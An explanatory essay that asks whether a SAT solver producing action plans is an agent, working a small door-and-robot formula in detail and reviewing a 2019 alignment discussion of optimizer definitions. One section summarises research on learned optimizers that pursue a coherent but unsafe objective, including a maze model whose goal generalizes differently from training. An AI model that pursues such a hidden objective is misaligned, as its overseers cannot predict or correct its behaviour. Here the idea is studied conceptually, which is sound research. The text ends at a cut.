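# Is a solver that plans actions an agent?

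## The question and the two meanings of "optimizer"

A SAT solver (SAT is short for "satisfiability") is a program that takes a formula of propositional logic, which is a statement built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". It searches for values of the variables that make the formula true, and reports if none exist. One formula may represent a sudoku and another a school timetable, but the solver treats both as variables to fill in.

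Since the early 1990s, researchers in automated planning have also given SAT solvers formulas that describe planning problems. Some variables represent the state of the world at successive moments, and others represent actions a robot could take. The formula specifies how each action affects the state and requires that the goal hold at the end. If the solver finds a solution, the values of the action variables give a list of actions to take.

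This makes the solver hard to classify. Hardly anyone would call the program an agent while it fills in sudokus, if "agent" means, roughly, something that acts so as to bring about certain outcomes. With the new formula, the same code returns a course of action that would bring about a stated outcome in the real world. Perhaps the program became an agent when somebody typed in the new formula, or perhaps it is no more an agent than before, and any agency lies in the robot or in the person who wrote the formula. In 2019 a group of people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, argued about this case in the comments under a short blog post. Their exchange is a useful introduction to the problem, partly because one of them changed his mind halfway through.

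### A robot and a door

Suppose a robot is in a room with a closed door, and somebody wants it on the other side. Two buttons are next to the door. The green one opens it and the red one does nothing. The robot can do one thing at a time: press green, press red or drive forward. Driving forward takes the robot through the door if the door is open and otherwise leaves it where it is.

The *environment* here is everything outside the program that the robot's actions could change: the room, the door, the buttons and the robot's body. The *dynamics* are the rules for how the state of that environment changes, with and without actions. One rule is that the green button opens the door. Another is that an open door stays open when nobody touches it. This rule is easy to forget, but a formula has to include it.

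A *world model* is a representation of the dynamics that can be used to predict what actions would do. An engineer may write it by hand, a program may learn it from data, or a person may have it in their head. It can also be wrong. If an electrician swaps the wires behind the two buttons overnight, the dynamics of the room change, but the model still predicts what the buttons did before.

A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions worked out in advance, such as "press green, then drive forward". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "press green while the door is closed, and drive forward once it is open". The two produce the same behaviour if nobody interferes with the door. If a passer-by pushes it shut just after the robot has opened it, the robot will drive into the closed door if it is following the plan, but press green again if it is following the policy.

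Neither of them moves anything. That takes an *executor*, such as a motor controller that turns "press green" into currents in the robot's arm, or a person who reads the printout, walks to the door and pushes the button. The *solver* is a program that takes a formally stated problem and returns a solution or reports that there is none. In the door example, it stops once it has returned the two-step plan.

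### Solving a problem and pushing the world

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), the post that started the exchange, observed that people use the word "optimizer" in two ways. The first refers to a system that solves a computational optimization problem, such as a SAT solver, a linear program solver, or gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce an error). Skalse labelled this sense "optimizer_1", or more plainly, a *formal optimizer*. The second refers to a system whose actions reliably push its surroundings towards some outcome, such as a human. Skalse labelled this sense "optimizer_2", or more plainly, an *environment optimizer*.

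Two examples are meant to show that a system can be either kind of optimizer without being the other. In the first, someone connects a linear program solver to the kind of simulated environment in which researchers train learning programs. A linear program solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, for instance the cheapest mix of animal feeds that still contains enough protein. Suppose its output, a row of numbers, controls the robot by the door, so that an even first number means "press green" and an odd one means "press red". The solver still finds excellent feed mixes and the robot presses buttons, but nothing about the feed problem makes the robot more likely to end up on the far side of the door.

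The reverse case is a simple tabular reinforcement learner. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. In the tabular version, the program keeps a table that estimates, for each situation and action, how much reward tends to follow. The door example needs only two rows ("door closed" and "door open"), with a column for each of the three actions. At first the robot tries actions mostly at random. Each time it reaches the far side, it receives a reward, and the program adjusts the numbers for the steps that led there. After enough attempts, the highest number in the "door closed" row is under "press green" and the highest in the "door open" row is under "drive forward". From then on the robot gets through every time. The program does this by looking up the current row and choosing the action with the highest number, without ever working out a sequence of actions or predicting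 what a button will do.

Skalse concluded that such a learner runs no internal optimization algorithm. That is a little too strong, since picking the largest of three numbers is a very small search, and updating the table is a way of reducing error. But the learner still differs from a solver that searches through millions of candidate assignments, and that difference doesn't depend on exactly how much search counts as optimization.

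A commenter pointed out that it is less obvious whether a SAT solver is a formal optimizer. Gradient descent reduces a loss and reinforcement learning increases a reward, but a formula is either true or false, so there seems to be nothing to maximize. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers are built as optimizers. Some, for example, look for the assignment that satisfies as many clauses (the separate conditions joined in the formula) as possible. The commenter accepted that SAT solvers can be used to optimize but denied that they do so intrinsically. Another participant suggested the test case of a solver that guesses all the variables at random until a guess works. It would solve the problem, but it would be odd to say that it optimized anything.

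In planning, it matters that a bare satisfiability problem does not rank its solutions. If the formula for the door allows five steps where two would do, a plan in which the robot first presses the red button three times for no reason satisfies the formula as well as any other. The word "optimizer" matters little to the question of agency, though. "Formal optimizer" can cover any system that solves a stated computational problem, and a SAT solver does that whether or not it increases some internal value as it runs.

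*Selection vs Control*, an essay written in response to the same discussions, divides optimization processes into two clusters, selection and control. Its author told Skalse that he thought this was the same distinction as Skalse's, though perhaps slightly broader. He added that the two kinds get mixed up in practice. Researchers often test a control method in a computer simulation, where they have direct access to the environment, and then make "improvements" that would be useless without that access. Evan Hubinger, who wrote a paper on learned optimization with Skalse and others, prefers to define such systems by their inner workings. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he called a system an optimizer if it internally searches according to some objective, and he reserves "agent" for one that searches over its own actions.

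Skalse thought that some well-known arguments about dangerous AI, including a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, move from the formal sense of "optimizer" to the environmental one without explaining the step. In his first example, he wrote that a linear program solver would have no tendency to push its environment anywhere unless someone connected the two "in a particularly creative way". That exception matters a good deal for the solver by the door. Skalse did not say what would count as creative, but writing the room's dynamics into the problem, so that every solution is a working plan, surely does.

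### Knowledge of the environment

Rohin Shah raised this case in September 2019, when he summarized Skalse's post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, and posted a draft of his comments under the post. He agreed that the distinction was important and proposed that it depends on whether the optimizer has knowledge about the environment. Textbook formal optimizers have none; the feed-mix solver, for example, contains nothing about doors. But if someone encoded the dynamics of the world as a SAT formula and used a "super-powerful SAT solver" to find the actions that achieve some goal, Shah wrote, the result "would look like the second kind of optimizer".

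The proposal explains Skalse's first example well. The wired-up feed solver doesn't push the room toward any particular outcome because its problem doesn't include how its numbers affect the door. If the problem did include this, the outputs would push the room toward a particular outcome. If the green and red buttons changed places and the engineer updated the formula, the planning solver's plan would change to suit, but the feed solver's numbers would stay the same.

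The proposal fits the other example less well. The tabular learner reliably gets the robot through the door, but its table contains no description of what buttons do. A commenter on the post made this objection to Shah in general terms, arguing that an algorithm can affect its surroundings effectively without a good model of them, because it "may simply have stumbled upon an effective strategy" and so have a good policy. Counting the table as knowledge because its numbers are high in the right places for a reason would make "knowledge" mean little more than "whatever makes the behaviour work", and the proposal would no longer explain anything. If knowledge strictly means having a world model, it does not seem necessary for affecting the environment effectively.

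A reader of the newsletter objected instead that knowledge was not sufficient. On an arbitrarily fast computer, a brute-force SAT solver, which tries every assignment in turn, can be arbitrarily good at solving formulas, including those that encode the dynamics of our world, without ever acting to change that world. The reader later added that he had been thinking of the solver's environment as the world around the computer, and that Skalse seemed to mean something else.

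### The plan that nobody carries out

Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, asked Shah under Skalse's post whether the super-powerful solver still belongs with the second kind if it finds the plans but doesn't execute them. Byrnes granted that this was a matter of terminology without a right answer, but said he was curious which categories Shah found natural. He wrote that the arrangement was more or less his own "Grand Vision" at the time for making artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) safe, except that the dynamics would come from self-supervised learning, in which a program learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, an essay on systems that learn this way, begins its observations on safety with the output channel.

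Shah replied that a solver that only finds plans "feels more like an optimizer_1". Now that Byrnes had raised the question, he wrote, the solver that acts in the world felt to him like both kinds of optimizer.

This concedes more than its tone suggests. The solver that prints its plan and the solver wired to the robot use the same formula, so any knowledge one has, the other has too. If they fall into different classes, knowledge of the environment cannot be what separates those classes. Calling the acting solver "both" causes no such problem, because Skalse had claimed only that a system can be one kind of optimizer without being the other.

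Executing a solver's output is also not enough to make the solver an agent. When the feed-mix solver is wired to the buttons, the robot carries out every instruction, but the instructions are meaningless.

| Arrangement | World model in the problem or program? | Does anything carry out the output? | Does the room move towards the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver on a sudoku | No | No | No |
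| Linear program solver wired to the buttons | No | Yes | Only by luck |
| SAT solver on the door formula, plan printed | Yes | No | Not unless somebody acts on the printout |
| SAT solver on the door formula, plan sent to the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes, as long as the formula fits the room |
| Tabular learner after training | No | Yes | Yes |

A solver can change the room only if it has both a model and an executor. The tabular learner can do it with an executor and a long history of trial and error, which apparently can replace the model. Shah based his answer on how the cases felt to him, and nobody in the thread developed it into an argument. Still, his revised verdicts fit the table better than his original proposal did.

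Skalse also commented on systems of this sort, replying to a reader who had argued that the most useful solvers would understand the world and eventually their own place in it. Skalse took the reader to be describing a system that outputs plans that would achieve some goal if implemented. He found it "quite plausible" that such a system would be, or would behave like, an environment optimizer, and said that this was compatible with his point. So he did not think that keeping a system from executing its plans is enough to rule out its being an environment optimizer.

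### Knowing about and caring about

Another commenter suggested that what matters may instead be whether the optimizer *cares* about the environment. The commenter suspected that this was in some sense equivalent to Shah's version, and was not satisfied with either.

The door formula shows how far the two ideas can be separated. One part describes the dynamics, and another requires the robot to be on the far side at the end. If we remove the goal, any history that obeys the rules of the room satisfies the formula, including one in which the robot presses the red button twice and stays where it is. If we remove the dynamics instead, the solver can set "robot on the far side" to true and fill in the actions arbitrarily, because nothing connects them with the result. A useful plan needs both parts. If "knowing" stands for the dynamics and "caring" for the goal, Shah's proposal left out the goal,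 although his example included one, since he had the solver look for actions "that accomplish some goal".

The commenter's suspicion that the two are the same also has some merit. In the formula, the goal is one more condition on the variables. It isn't labeled as a goal, and the solver handles it the same way as the rule about the green button. This makes "caring" an awkward word for how the solver treats its goal. Someone who cares about getting through a door will usually try again when it sticks, but the solver stops once it returns a plan. A stuck door has no effect on it unless somebody writes a new formula and runs the solver again.

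### What the exchange leaves open

The thread did not resolve what a world model contributes. The model clearly turns a solver's output from noise into a plan, but the tabular learner seems to do without one. Its table might contain the same information in another form, in which case Shah's first proposal would be closer to the truth than his second thoughts suggest. Or there may be two separate ways to act effectively, one through a model and one through practice.

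It is equally unclear what execution contributes to agency. The printed plan and the plan sent to the robot consist of the same two steps. The only difference may be one cable, and a person who follows the printout exactly could take its place. It would be strange if adding a cable turned something into an agent, but also strange if it made no difference, since the robot gets through the door only when the plan is sent to it.

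Both of these depend on which system people are classifying. One commenter asked Skalse what should count as a SAT solver's environment, since the word has a formal definition in reinforcement learning but not for solvers. The newsletter reader with the brute-force solver ran into the same difficulty. "The solver" may mean the program alone, which is the same for sudokus and doors and contains no knowledge of either. It may mean the program together with the formula, which contains the knowledge and the goal. It may also include the robot. If the system includes the person who wrote the formula because she wanted the robot in the next room, it contains an agent whether or not the program is one.

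## How a description of the world becomes a formula that yields actions

Looking at a complete formula makes it easier to say what belongs to the solver, what belongs to the formula and what belongs to the robot. The door example is small enough to write out in full and check by hand.

A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one way of filling in its variables makes it true. Kvarnström (2018), in *Planning by Translation to Propositional Satisfiability*, gives an example with three variables, "walking", "alive" and "breathing". His formula requires that a person who is walking is alive, that a person who is alive is breathing, and that the person is breathing. Three of the eight ways to set these variables to true or false satisfy the formula. In one, the person is breathing but not alive. This is absurd, but the formula has no rule against it, so a solver may return any of the three.

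### From a planning problem to a formula

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed planning with SAT solvers in 1992. Until then, researchers had treated planning as deduction or as a search problem that needed its own algorithms. In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* (2006), Kautz recalled that the idea began as a way to generate interesting SAT problems and did not look like a practical way to plan.

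Rintanen (2021), in *Planning and SAT*, gives the construction in general form. A planning problem consists of some true-or-false state variables, a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects. An effect can be conditional, as in "if the door is closed, it becomes open". The encoding makes a fresh copy of every state variable for each moment in time, and the formula for a plan of *t* actions is

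ι ∧ T(0) ∧ T(1) ∧ … ∧ T(t − 1) ∧ G@t

where ∧ means "and". The first part, ι, fixes all the state variables at time 0. Each T(i) requires that some possible action lead from the state at time i to the state at time i + 1. The last part, G@t, requires the goal to hold at time t. Rintanen's theorem is that this formula is satisfiable if and only if some sequence of t actions leads from the starting state to the goal.

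It is easy to see why the theorem holds. If a plan works, the record of the state after each action satisfies the formula. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula describes a possible history that ends at the goal, because it begins with the real starting state at time 0 and each T(i) allows only a state that some action would produce from the one before.

This basic version has no variables for actions. The solver returns a series of states, and the planner infers which action must have caused each change. Many encodings, including the door formula below, add a variable for every action at every step, which makes the result easier to read.

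### The door in 25 clauses

The room needs a few changes first. The red button now opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open, and the green button does nothing. The robot can now drive forward (Go) only when the door is open, whereas before it could drive at a closed door and stay where it was.

Two state variables are enough. "open" is true when the door is open, and "inB" is true when the robot is in the second room, B. The actions are Red, Green and Go, with at most one per step. For the step from time t to time t + 1, the dynamics come to eleven clauses:

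| | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not Red(t) or not Green(t) | Never both buttons at once |
| 2 | not Red(t) or not Go(t) | Never red button and driving at once |
| 3 | not Green(t) or not Go(t) | Never green button and driving at once |
| 4 | not Go(t) or open(t) | Go needs an open door |
| 5 | not Go(t) or inB(t+1) | After Go, the robot is in B |
| 6 | not inB(t) or inB(t+1) | A robot in B stays there |
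| 7 | inB(t) or not inB(t+1) or Go(t) | Only Go gets the robot into B |
| 8 | not Red(t) or not open(t) or not open(t+1) | Red closes an open door |
| 9 | not Red(t) or open(t) or open(t+1) | Red opens a closed door |
| 10 | Red(t) or not open(t) or open(t+1) | Without Red, an open door stays open |
| 11 | Red(t) or open(t) or not open(t+1) | Without Red, a closed door stays closed |

Clauses 6, 7, 10 and 11 are *frame axioms*, which keep things as they are unless something changes them. Kautz, McAllester and Selman (1996), in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, call the kind used in 7, 10 and 11 "explanatory". Under these axioms, if a fact has changed, one of the actions that can change it must have occurred. The green button has no effect, so Green appears only in the clauses that rule out doing two things at once.

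Three more clauses give the start and the goal: not open(0), not inB(0), and inB at the last moment.

At horizon 1, the formula has 7 variables and 14 clauses, and no solution. The robot must be in B at time 1 but didn't start there, so clause 7 requires Go(0). Clause 4 then requires the door to be open at time 0, but the start clause requires it to be closed.

Horizon 2 has 12 variables, 25 clauses and 4,096 possible assignments. The solver does not need to try them, because each value forces the next:

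- The door is closed at time 0, so clause 4 makes Go(0) false.
- The robot did not start in B and did not drive, so clause 7 makes inB(1) false.
- The robot is in B at time 2, so clause 7, applied to the second step, makes Go(1) true.
- Clause 4 then makes open(1) true.
- The door was closed at time 0 and is open at time 1, so clause 11 makes Red(0) true.
- Clauses 1 to 3 make Green(0), Red(1) and Green(1) false, and clause 10 makes open(2) true.

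All twelve variables now have a value, and checking the 25 clauses confirms that they all hold. The only solution is Red, then Go.

In the door example, the solver worked out the second action before the first. Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Pushing the Envelope*, counted this freedom of order as an advantage. Most planning systems of the time had to search strictly forward from the start or backward from the goal, but a SAT solver can draw conclusions from both ends and the middle. Kautz and Selman also ran a quick simplifier over every formula before the main search to make forced deductions like those in the door example. The simplifier alone would solve that example. Larger problems usually have choices that nothing forces, so the solver has to guess and go back when a guess turns out to be wrong.

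### Raising the horizon

The planner sets the horizon in a loop outside the solver. It writes the formula for horizon 0, then 1, then 2, and runs the solver on each until one is satisfiable. If the solver finds no solution at t − 1 and finds one at t, t is the length of the shortest plan. Kautz and Selman mention a faster search that doubles the horizon and then narrows it down. If the shortest plan has 7 steps, this search tries horizons 2, 4, 8, 6 and 7.

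If there is no plan at one horizon, a longer plan may still exist, so the loop also needs a rule for when to stop. A shortest plan never passes through the same state twice, and the door example has four possible states, so if three steps are not enough, no plan exists. With *n* state variables, the same argument gives a limit of 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is over a million for 20 variables and useless in practice.

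The formulas that take longest to solve tend to be the last unsatisfiable ones, at horizons just below the first that allows a plan. Rintanen therefore describes planners that work on several horizons at once and stop when any of them yields a plan. They can be far faster than trying one horizon at a time, but the plan they return may not be the shortest.

### One formula, three questions

Three of the 25 clauses are about what somebody wants to know, and the other 22 describe the room. A person can ask the same solver quite different questions by changing only those three.

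| What somebody fixes | Question | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed and robot in the first room at time 0; Red at both steps | What will happen? | The door opens and closes again, and the robot stays where it is |
| Robot in the first room at time 0 and in B at time 1 | What happened? | The door was already open, and the robot drove through |
| Door closed and robot in the first room at time 0; robot in B at time 2 | What should the robot do? | Red, then Go |

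Prediction works because the rules are deterministic. If the start and the actions are fixed, there is one possible history, or none if an action is impossible. If only the start is fixed, the two-step formula has ten solutions, one for each thing the robot can do, including nothing. Adding the goal clause leaves only one of these solutions.

Explanation and planning are even closer than the table shows, because they can use the same formula. Suppose a security guard knows that the robot was behind a closed door at time 0 and in B at time 2, and wants to know how it got out. Her formula has exactly the same clauses as the engineer's planning formula, though inB(2) is an observation for her and a goal for him. The solver returns the same twelve values, which she reads as "it pressed red and drove through" and he reads as "press red and drive through".

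The last clause can also describe an unwanted outcome. *Planning as satisfiability* (Rintanen, Heljanko and Niemelä, 2006) points out that its methods apply directly to *bounded model checking*, in which engineers look for ways a system could reach a forbidden state within a given number of steps. If B is a stairwell, a safety engineer would write the same 25 clauses, hope that the solver finds no solution, and treat "Red, then Go" as a fault to repair.

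The formula contains a condition on the final state. Only a person, or a program that sends the answer to a robot, can make that condition a goal. So it was too simple to say, when comparing the solver alone with the solver and its formula, that the formula contains the goal.

### Which variables are the actions?

In Kautz and Selman's experiments, the solvers had "no explicit indication as to what stood for a goal" or for an action. Solvers usually read a formula as rows of numbers. If open(0) is variable 1 and Go(0) is variable 5, the rule that Go needs an open door is written as "-5 1". The planner keeps a separate list on which 5 means "drive forward at the first step", and the solver never uses that list.

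The actions determine the states, but Kautz and colleagues note that one can usually also tell from two consecutive states which action took place. The actions therefore can't be identified by their role in the formula, as the free choices from which the states follow, and a program can remove either kind of variable. For a delivery problem with trucks and aeroplanes, Kautz and Selman wrote by hand a formula with no action variables. One rule covered loading without mentioning it, by requiring that a package at some location either stay there or be in a vehicle parked there at the next moment.

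Logical deduction can also remove the actions Red, Green and Go from the door formula, which leaves two rules for each step: a robot in B stays there, and whenever the robot moves into B, the door is open both before and after. At horizon 2, the six remaining state variables have one solution, in which the door is closed, then the door is open, then the robot is in B. Someone who knows what the red button does can work out the actions from these states.

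Planning formulas repeat each fact through time and link each action to its preconditions and effects, and some solvers exploit this pattern. *Planning as Satisfiability*, an online overview of the field, describes planners that use a special rule for choosing which variable to guess next, so that the solver works backward from the goal. Their code treats actions differently from facts, but not as the solver's own actions. In the delivery problem, a solution can have several trucks and aeroplanes moving in the same time step, and no single vehicle, let alone the solver, makes all of these moves.

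### Solutions that nobody intended

A planning formula that is missing a rule can produce an impossible plan, just as the missing rule in Kvarnström's example produced someone who was breathing but not alive.

Suppose the engineer forgets clause 4, which requires an open door for Go. Horizon 1 now has a solution in which the robot drives straight into B while the door is closed. This assignment satisfies every remaining clause, so the solver has made no error. Horizon 2 has seven solutions, only one of which the robot could carry out, but the loop never reaches it because it stops at the first solution it finds. A search for the shortest plan is especially prone to this kind of mistake, since a missing rule often opens a shortcut.

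The frame axioms are just as necessary. Without clause 11, the formula allows a closed door to open by itself, so the solver may return a plan in which the robot waits one step and then drives. A robot that followed this plan would hit the closed door.

Kautz and Selman write that the rules for the satisfiability approach have to be stronger than those for planning by deduction, because they must exclude all "unintended" models. A *model* is an assignment that satisfies the formula. Kautz and colleagues add that some of these unintended models are harmless in deduction. A deductive planner has to prove that the goal will hold, and with fewer rules it can prove less, so a gap in its rules may make it miss a good plan. But a SAT-based planner needs only one assignment that breaks no rule, and more assignments qualify when there are fewer rules.

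Kautz and Selman's 1992 paper gave conditions that guarantee every solution is a valid plan: each action implies its preconditions and effects, exactly one action happens at a time, the starting state is fully specified, and anything an action doesn't affect stays the same. The door formula meets these conditions except that it allows a step with no action. This is safe because its explanatory frame axioms allow a change only when an action causes it.

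Another encoding allows some unintended solutions, which are repaired afterwards. In a version based on Graphplan, an earlier planning system, an action implies its preconditions but not its effects. The solver can therefore mark an action as performed without its effects occurring. Kautz and colleagues have the program that reads the solution delete such actions, so the solver's output is not yet the plan, even when every variable has a sensible name.

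### What the formula leaves out

Rintanen's theorem connects the formula with a description of the room. It does not establish that the description is right, and the solver cannot check whether it is.

If the red button also rings an alarm downstairs, the plan doesn't change, because the formula has no variable for the alarm. The solver therefore can't plan to avoid the noise or to cause it. If a second door leads into B, the solver will still report that there is no plan when the first door is stuck, because clause 7 allows only one way in. The formula also stays the same if somebody rewires the buttons.

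An engineer can't represent ignorance of a fact just by leaving it out of the formula, because the solver can then assign it either value. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the door is open at the start and leaves out the clause "not open(0)". At horizon 1, the solver sets open(0) to true and returns "Go". This plan works if the door starts open, but the engineer wanted a plan that works whether it starts open or closed.

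To ask for that, she needs a richer language, such as *quantified Boolean formulas*, which can contain "there is" and "for all". Rintanen gives a formula that requires a plan such that, for every combination of unknown facts and chance events, some history that follows the plan reaches the goal. In the toggling room, no fixed plan meets this condition, because in one of the two cases the door will be closed when the robot first tries to go through. If the robot can bump into the door without harm, as in the earlier version of the room, "Go, Red, Go" works from either start.

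A robot with a camera doesn't need such tricks, because it can follow a policy. Rintanen notes that the solution then has to branch or assign an action to each observation. Finding such a solution is harder in general, but an ordinary SAT solver can do it under some restrictions. He describes a construction by Chatterjee and colleagues in which a variable stands for "on this observation, take this action", and the formula requires that the goal remain reachable from every state the robot can get into.

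For the door, the solver would return "closed: Red; open: Go". Apart from the colour of the button, this is the rule the tabular learner found by trial and error. The difference between a plan and a policy therefore does not distinguish solvers from agents.

Neither of Rintanen's "for all" conditions involves probabilities. If a button sometimes fails and the failure rate matters, the problem requires *stochastic satisfiability*, which adds random choices to the formula.

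### How far the method scales

The door formula grows slowly, by 5 variables and 11 clauses per step. Rintanen shows that standard encodings grow in proportion to the horizon and to the size of the problem description. But some problems need extremely long plans. Moving *n* discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 30 discs take more than a billion. The formula would need a copy of every variable for each move.

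This is why classical planning, in which the start is known and every action has a certain result, is harder in the worst case than satisfiability. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Kautz and Selman point out that planning is also NP-complete if one asks only for plans of moderate length. With uncertain results and limited sensing, planning is harder than PSPACE, and Rintanen notes that limiting the plan's length is then not enough to bring it down to NP.

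The planner often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. It has to write out the entire formula before the solver can start, which Kautz in 2006 called the most fundamental limitation of the approach. With many objects, and actions that involve several of them, the formula may not fit in any machine's memory.

Within these limits, the method's performance has been uneven. In 1996 Kautz and Selman's solver took 22 seconds on a block-stacking problem on which Graphplan ran for more than seven hours. By the planning competition of 2000 their system's performance was, in Kautz's word, "abysmal". In 2004 a new version won the track for optimal plans by a wide margin, although it encoded problems in no new way. Kautz credits harder competition problems and better SAT solvers. The planner had become much better largely because these general-purpose solvers had improved at filling in variables.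 One airport problem had about 250,000 variables and nearly 14 million clauses. Two solvers from 1997 failed on it, one from 2001 took 14 minutes, and one from 2004 took 13 seconds.

*Planning as Satisfiability* also compares planners on 1,920 problems made from graph puzzles, with five minutes for each. A SAT-based planner with general-purpose search rules solved 599, a version with planning-specific rules solved 439, and the best planner that searches through states directly solved 291. On the usual competition problems, the planning-specific rules did better than the general-purpose ones. In the 2014 competition, SAT-based planners came second and third in the track for finding plans quickly. These results do not show how such planners rank in 2025 or 2026, since both SAT solvers and their rivals have had more than a decade to improve.

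### Does a SAT solver optimize?

The commenters on Skalse's post disagreed about whether a SAT solver optimizes anything, and the answer depends on the solver. Kautz and Selman used two. The first, Tableau, searches systematically. It tries a value for a variable, works out what follows, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. It may use rules of thumb to choose which values to try, but it isn't designed to increase a score.

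The second, Walksat, does have a score, which is the number of false clauses. It starts from a random assignment, picks a false clause and changes one of its variables. It usually changes the variable that would make the fewest other clauses false, but sometimes departs from this rule to avoid getting stuck. Walksat optimizes in the sense that it works to reduce the number of false clauses.

The number of satisfied clauses is a poor guide to how good a plan is. At horizon 1, where the door formula has no solution, three different assignments each satisfy 13 of the 14 clauses. In one, the robot does nothing and misses the goal of reaching B. In another, it breaks the dynamics by driving through a closed door. In the third, the starting state is wrong because the door is already open.

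The loop around the solver optimizes in a more useful sense, because it looks for the shortest plan. Each run only determines whether a plan exists at a given horizon, but if there is none at one horizon and there is one at the next, the second horizon is the minimum. On one problem with 19 blocks, Walksat found a plan of 36 moves in about 16 minutes but could not have shown that it was the shortest, since it cannot prove that a formula has no solution. Tableau proved that 34 moves were not enough but never found the plan. Moves in that formula were counted in pairs, so the two results together established 36 as the minimum.

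If plans differ in ways other than length, an engineer can use *MaxSAT*, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. As the three tied assignments show, clauses shouldn't all count equally. MaxSAT solvers therefore accept both hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, which each have a weight. In the door example, the clauses for the dynamics, the start and the goal would be hard. A soft clause against each button press would make the solver choose a plan with one press over a plan with three.

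## Definitions of an agent applied to the solver

With a complete formula at hand, it is possible to check what a definition of "agent" or "optimizer" implies for particular systems. Three are worth comparing:

- The *bare solver* is the program working on a formula that has nothing to do with the room, such as a sudoku.
- The *planning solver* is the same program working on the door formula. It prints "Red, then Go" and stops.
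- The *connected solver* is the planning solver plus a motor controller that carries out the printed plan without checking the door.

Few of the people who proposed the definitions discussed a SAT solver that plans, so most of the verdicts on these three systems are inferences from the definitions, not judgments those people made.

### Searching with an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. The optimizer is the cap's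 designer, who searched through possible ways to keep water in.

The paper states that planning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible plans and pick those that do well. The planning solver is therefore an optimizer, and so is the solver connected to a robot, since adding the robot doesn't change the search. The bare solver also qualifies if "all clauses true" counts as an objective. This objective is crude, with only two possible scores, but the formula is stored in the computer's memory and the program checks candidate solutions against it.

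The planning solver's objective is to make all 25 clauses true, not only to get the robot into B. An assignment in which the robot drives through a closed door fails, just as one in which it stays in the first room does. None of the clauses is labelled as the goal, but that makes no difference. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Hubinger about a maze program by a bad programmer. A variable called "my_utility" contains a function for the longest path, but the function called "my_maximizer" actually minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the reverse of the labelled one. By the same reasoning, the planning solver's objective is whatever its search selects for, which is a history that obeys the rules of the room and ends in B.

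The word "search" is harder to apply. In the door formula at horizon 2, each value forces the next, so the solver never has to guess. If drawing forced conclusions isn't searching, the same program counts as an optimizer on a large delivery problem but not on the door problem. It seems more sensible to say the program runs a search algorithm that needed no guesses here. But a simpler program that could only draw forced conclusions would find the same plan, and it would probably not be an optimizer under this definition.

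Hubinger defended a definition based on internal structure because systems that behave identically at first can act differently later. Suppose someone trains a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then puts it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that looks for the exit and one that looks for the arrow behave identically in training. Hubinger argued that to predict which way a model will go in the larger maze, one has to consider what kinds of internal structure training favours.

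The paper's ultimate concern is systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that a system that searches has enough structure to do this, but a footnote calls it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Search is therefore a stand-in for the tendency to push towards such an objective. For systems that don't search, the paper uses the term *behavioural objective*, roughly the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. The trained table that gets the robot through the door has a meaningful behavioural objective. Even a brick has one, but only in the trivial sense that whatever it does counts as its objective.

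### Whose action is it?

In a comment on *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Hubinger defined an agent as an optimizer that searches over "what its own action should be". Whether the solver meets this definition depends on whether the actions it plans count as its own.

If any output counts as an action, then printing an assignment is one, and the solver searches for an assignment to print. It does the same when it solves a sudoku, so the bare solver would also be an agent, and "agent" would mean no more than "optimizer".

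A much stricter reading requires the system to represent the actions as its own. None of the three systems does this, since the solver treats the action variables like any other variables.

The most natural reading is probably that a system's own actions are those it will carry out. On this reading, the planning solver isn't an agent, because it doesn't carry out any actions. The connected solver is an agent as long as "the system" includes the robot.

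The engineer and the security guard use the same formula, so the solver goes through the same steps for both. On this reading, though, it has searched for what the system's own action should be if the engineer sends the result to the robot, and for what somebody else's action was if the guard reads it. Hubinger said he preferred his definition because it describes a mechanism and not behaviour, but applying it here requires checking where the result is sent as well as how the search works.

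A more detailed formula could reduce this dependence. The door formula describes a door and a robot but no computer. If it also described the computer, and specified that printing a particular number makes the robot drive, the search would cover the effects of the system's own output. Someone could then find the connection between the number and the robot's movement in the formula, although the formula could still be wrong about it.

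Another commenter asked Hubinger whether an agent would then be a special case of a formal optimizer. The commenter wrote that, if so, the definition was not close to what people might want from the word "consequentialist", which should also cover programs that do more than perform well on a formal problem. The definition does make every agent an optimizer, so it excludes anything that acts effectively without searching.

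In the door example, suppose a solver finds the policy "closed: Red; open: Go", and the engineer copies it into the robot and takes the solver away. The robot now gets into B from any starting state, and if somebody shuts the door in front of it, it presses the red button again. Under Hubinger's definition, this robot isn't an agent because it runs no search, but the connected solver is, even though its robot gets stuck as soon as somebody shuts the door. If that classification seems backwards, that is a reason to define agents by their effects.

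### Ending up in the same place

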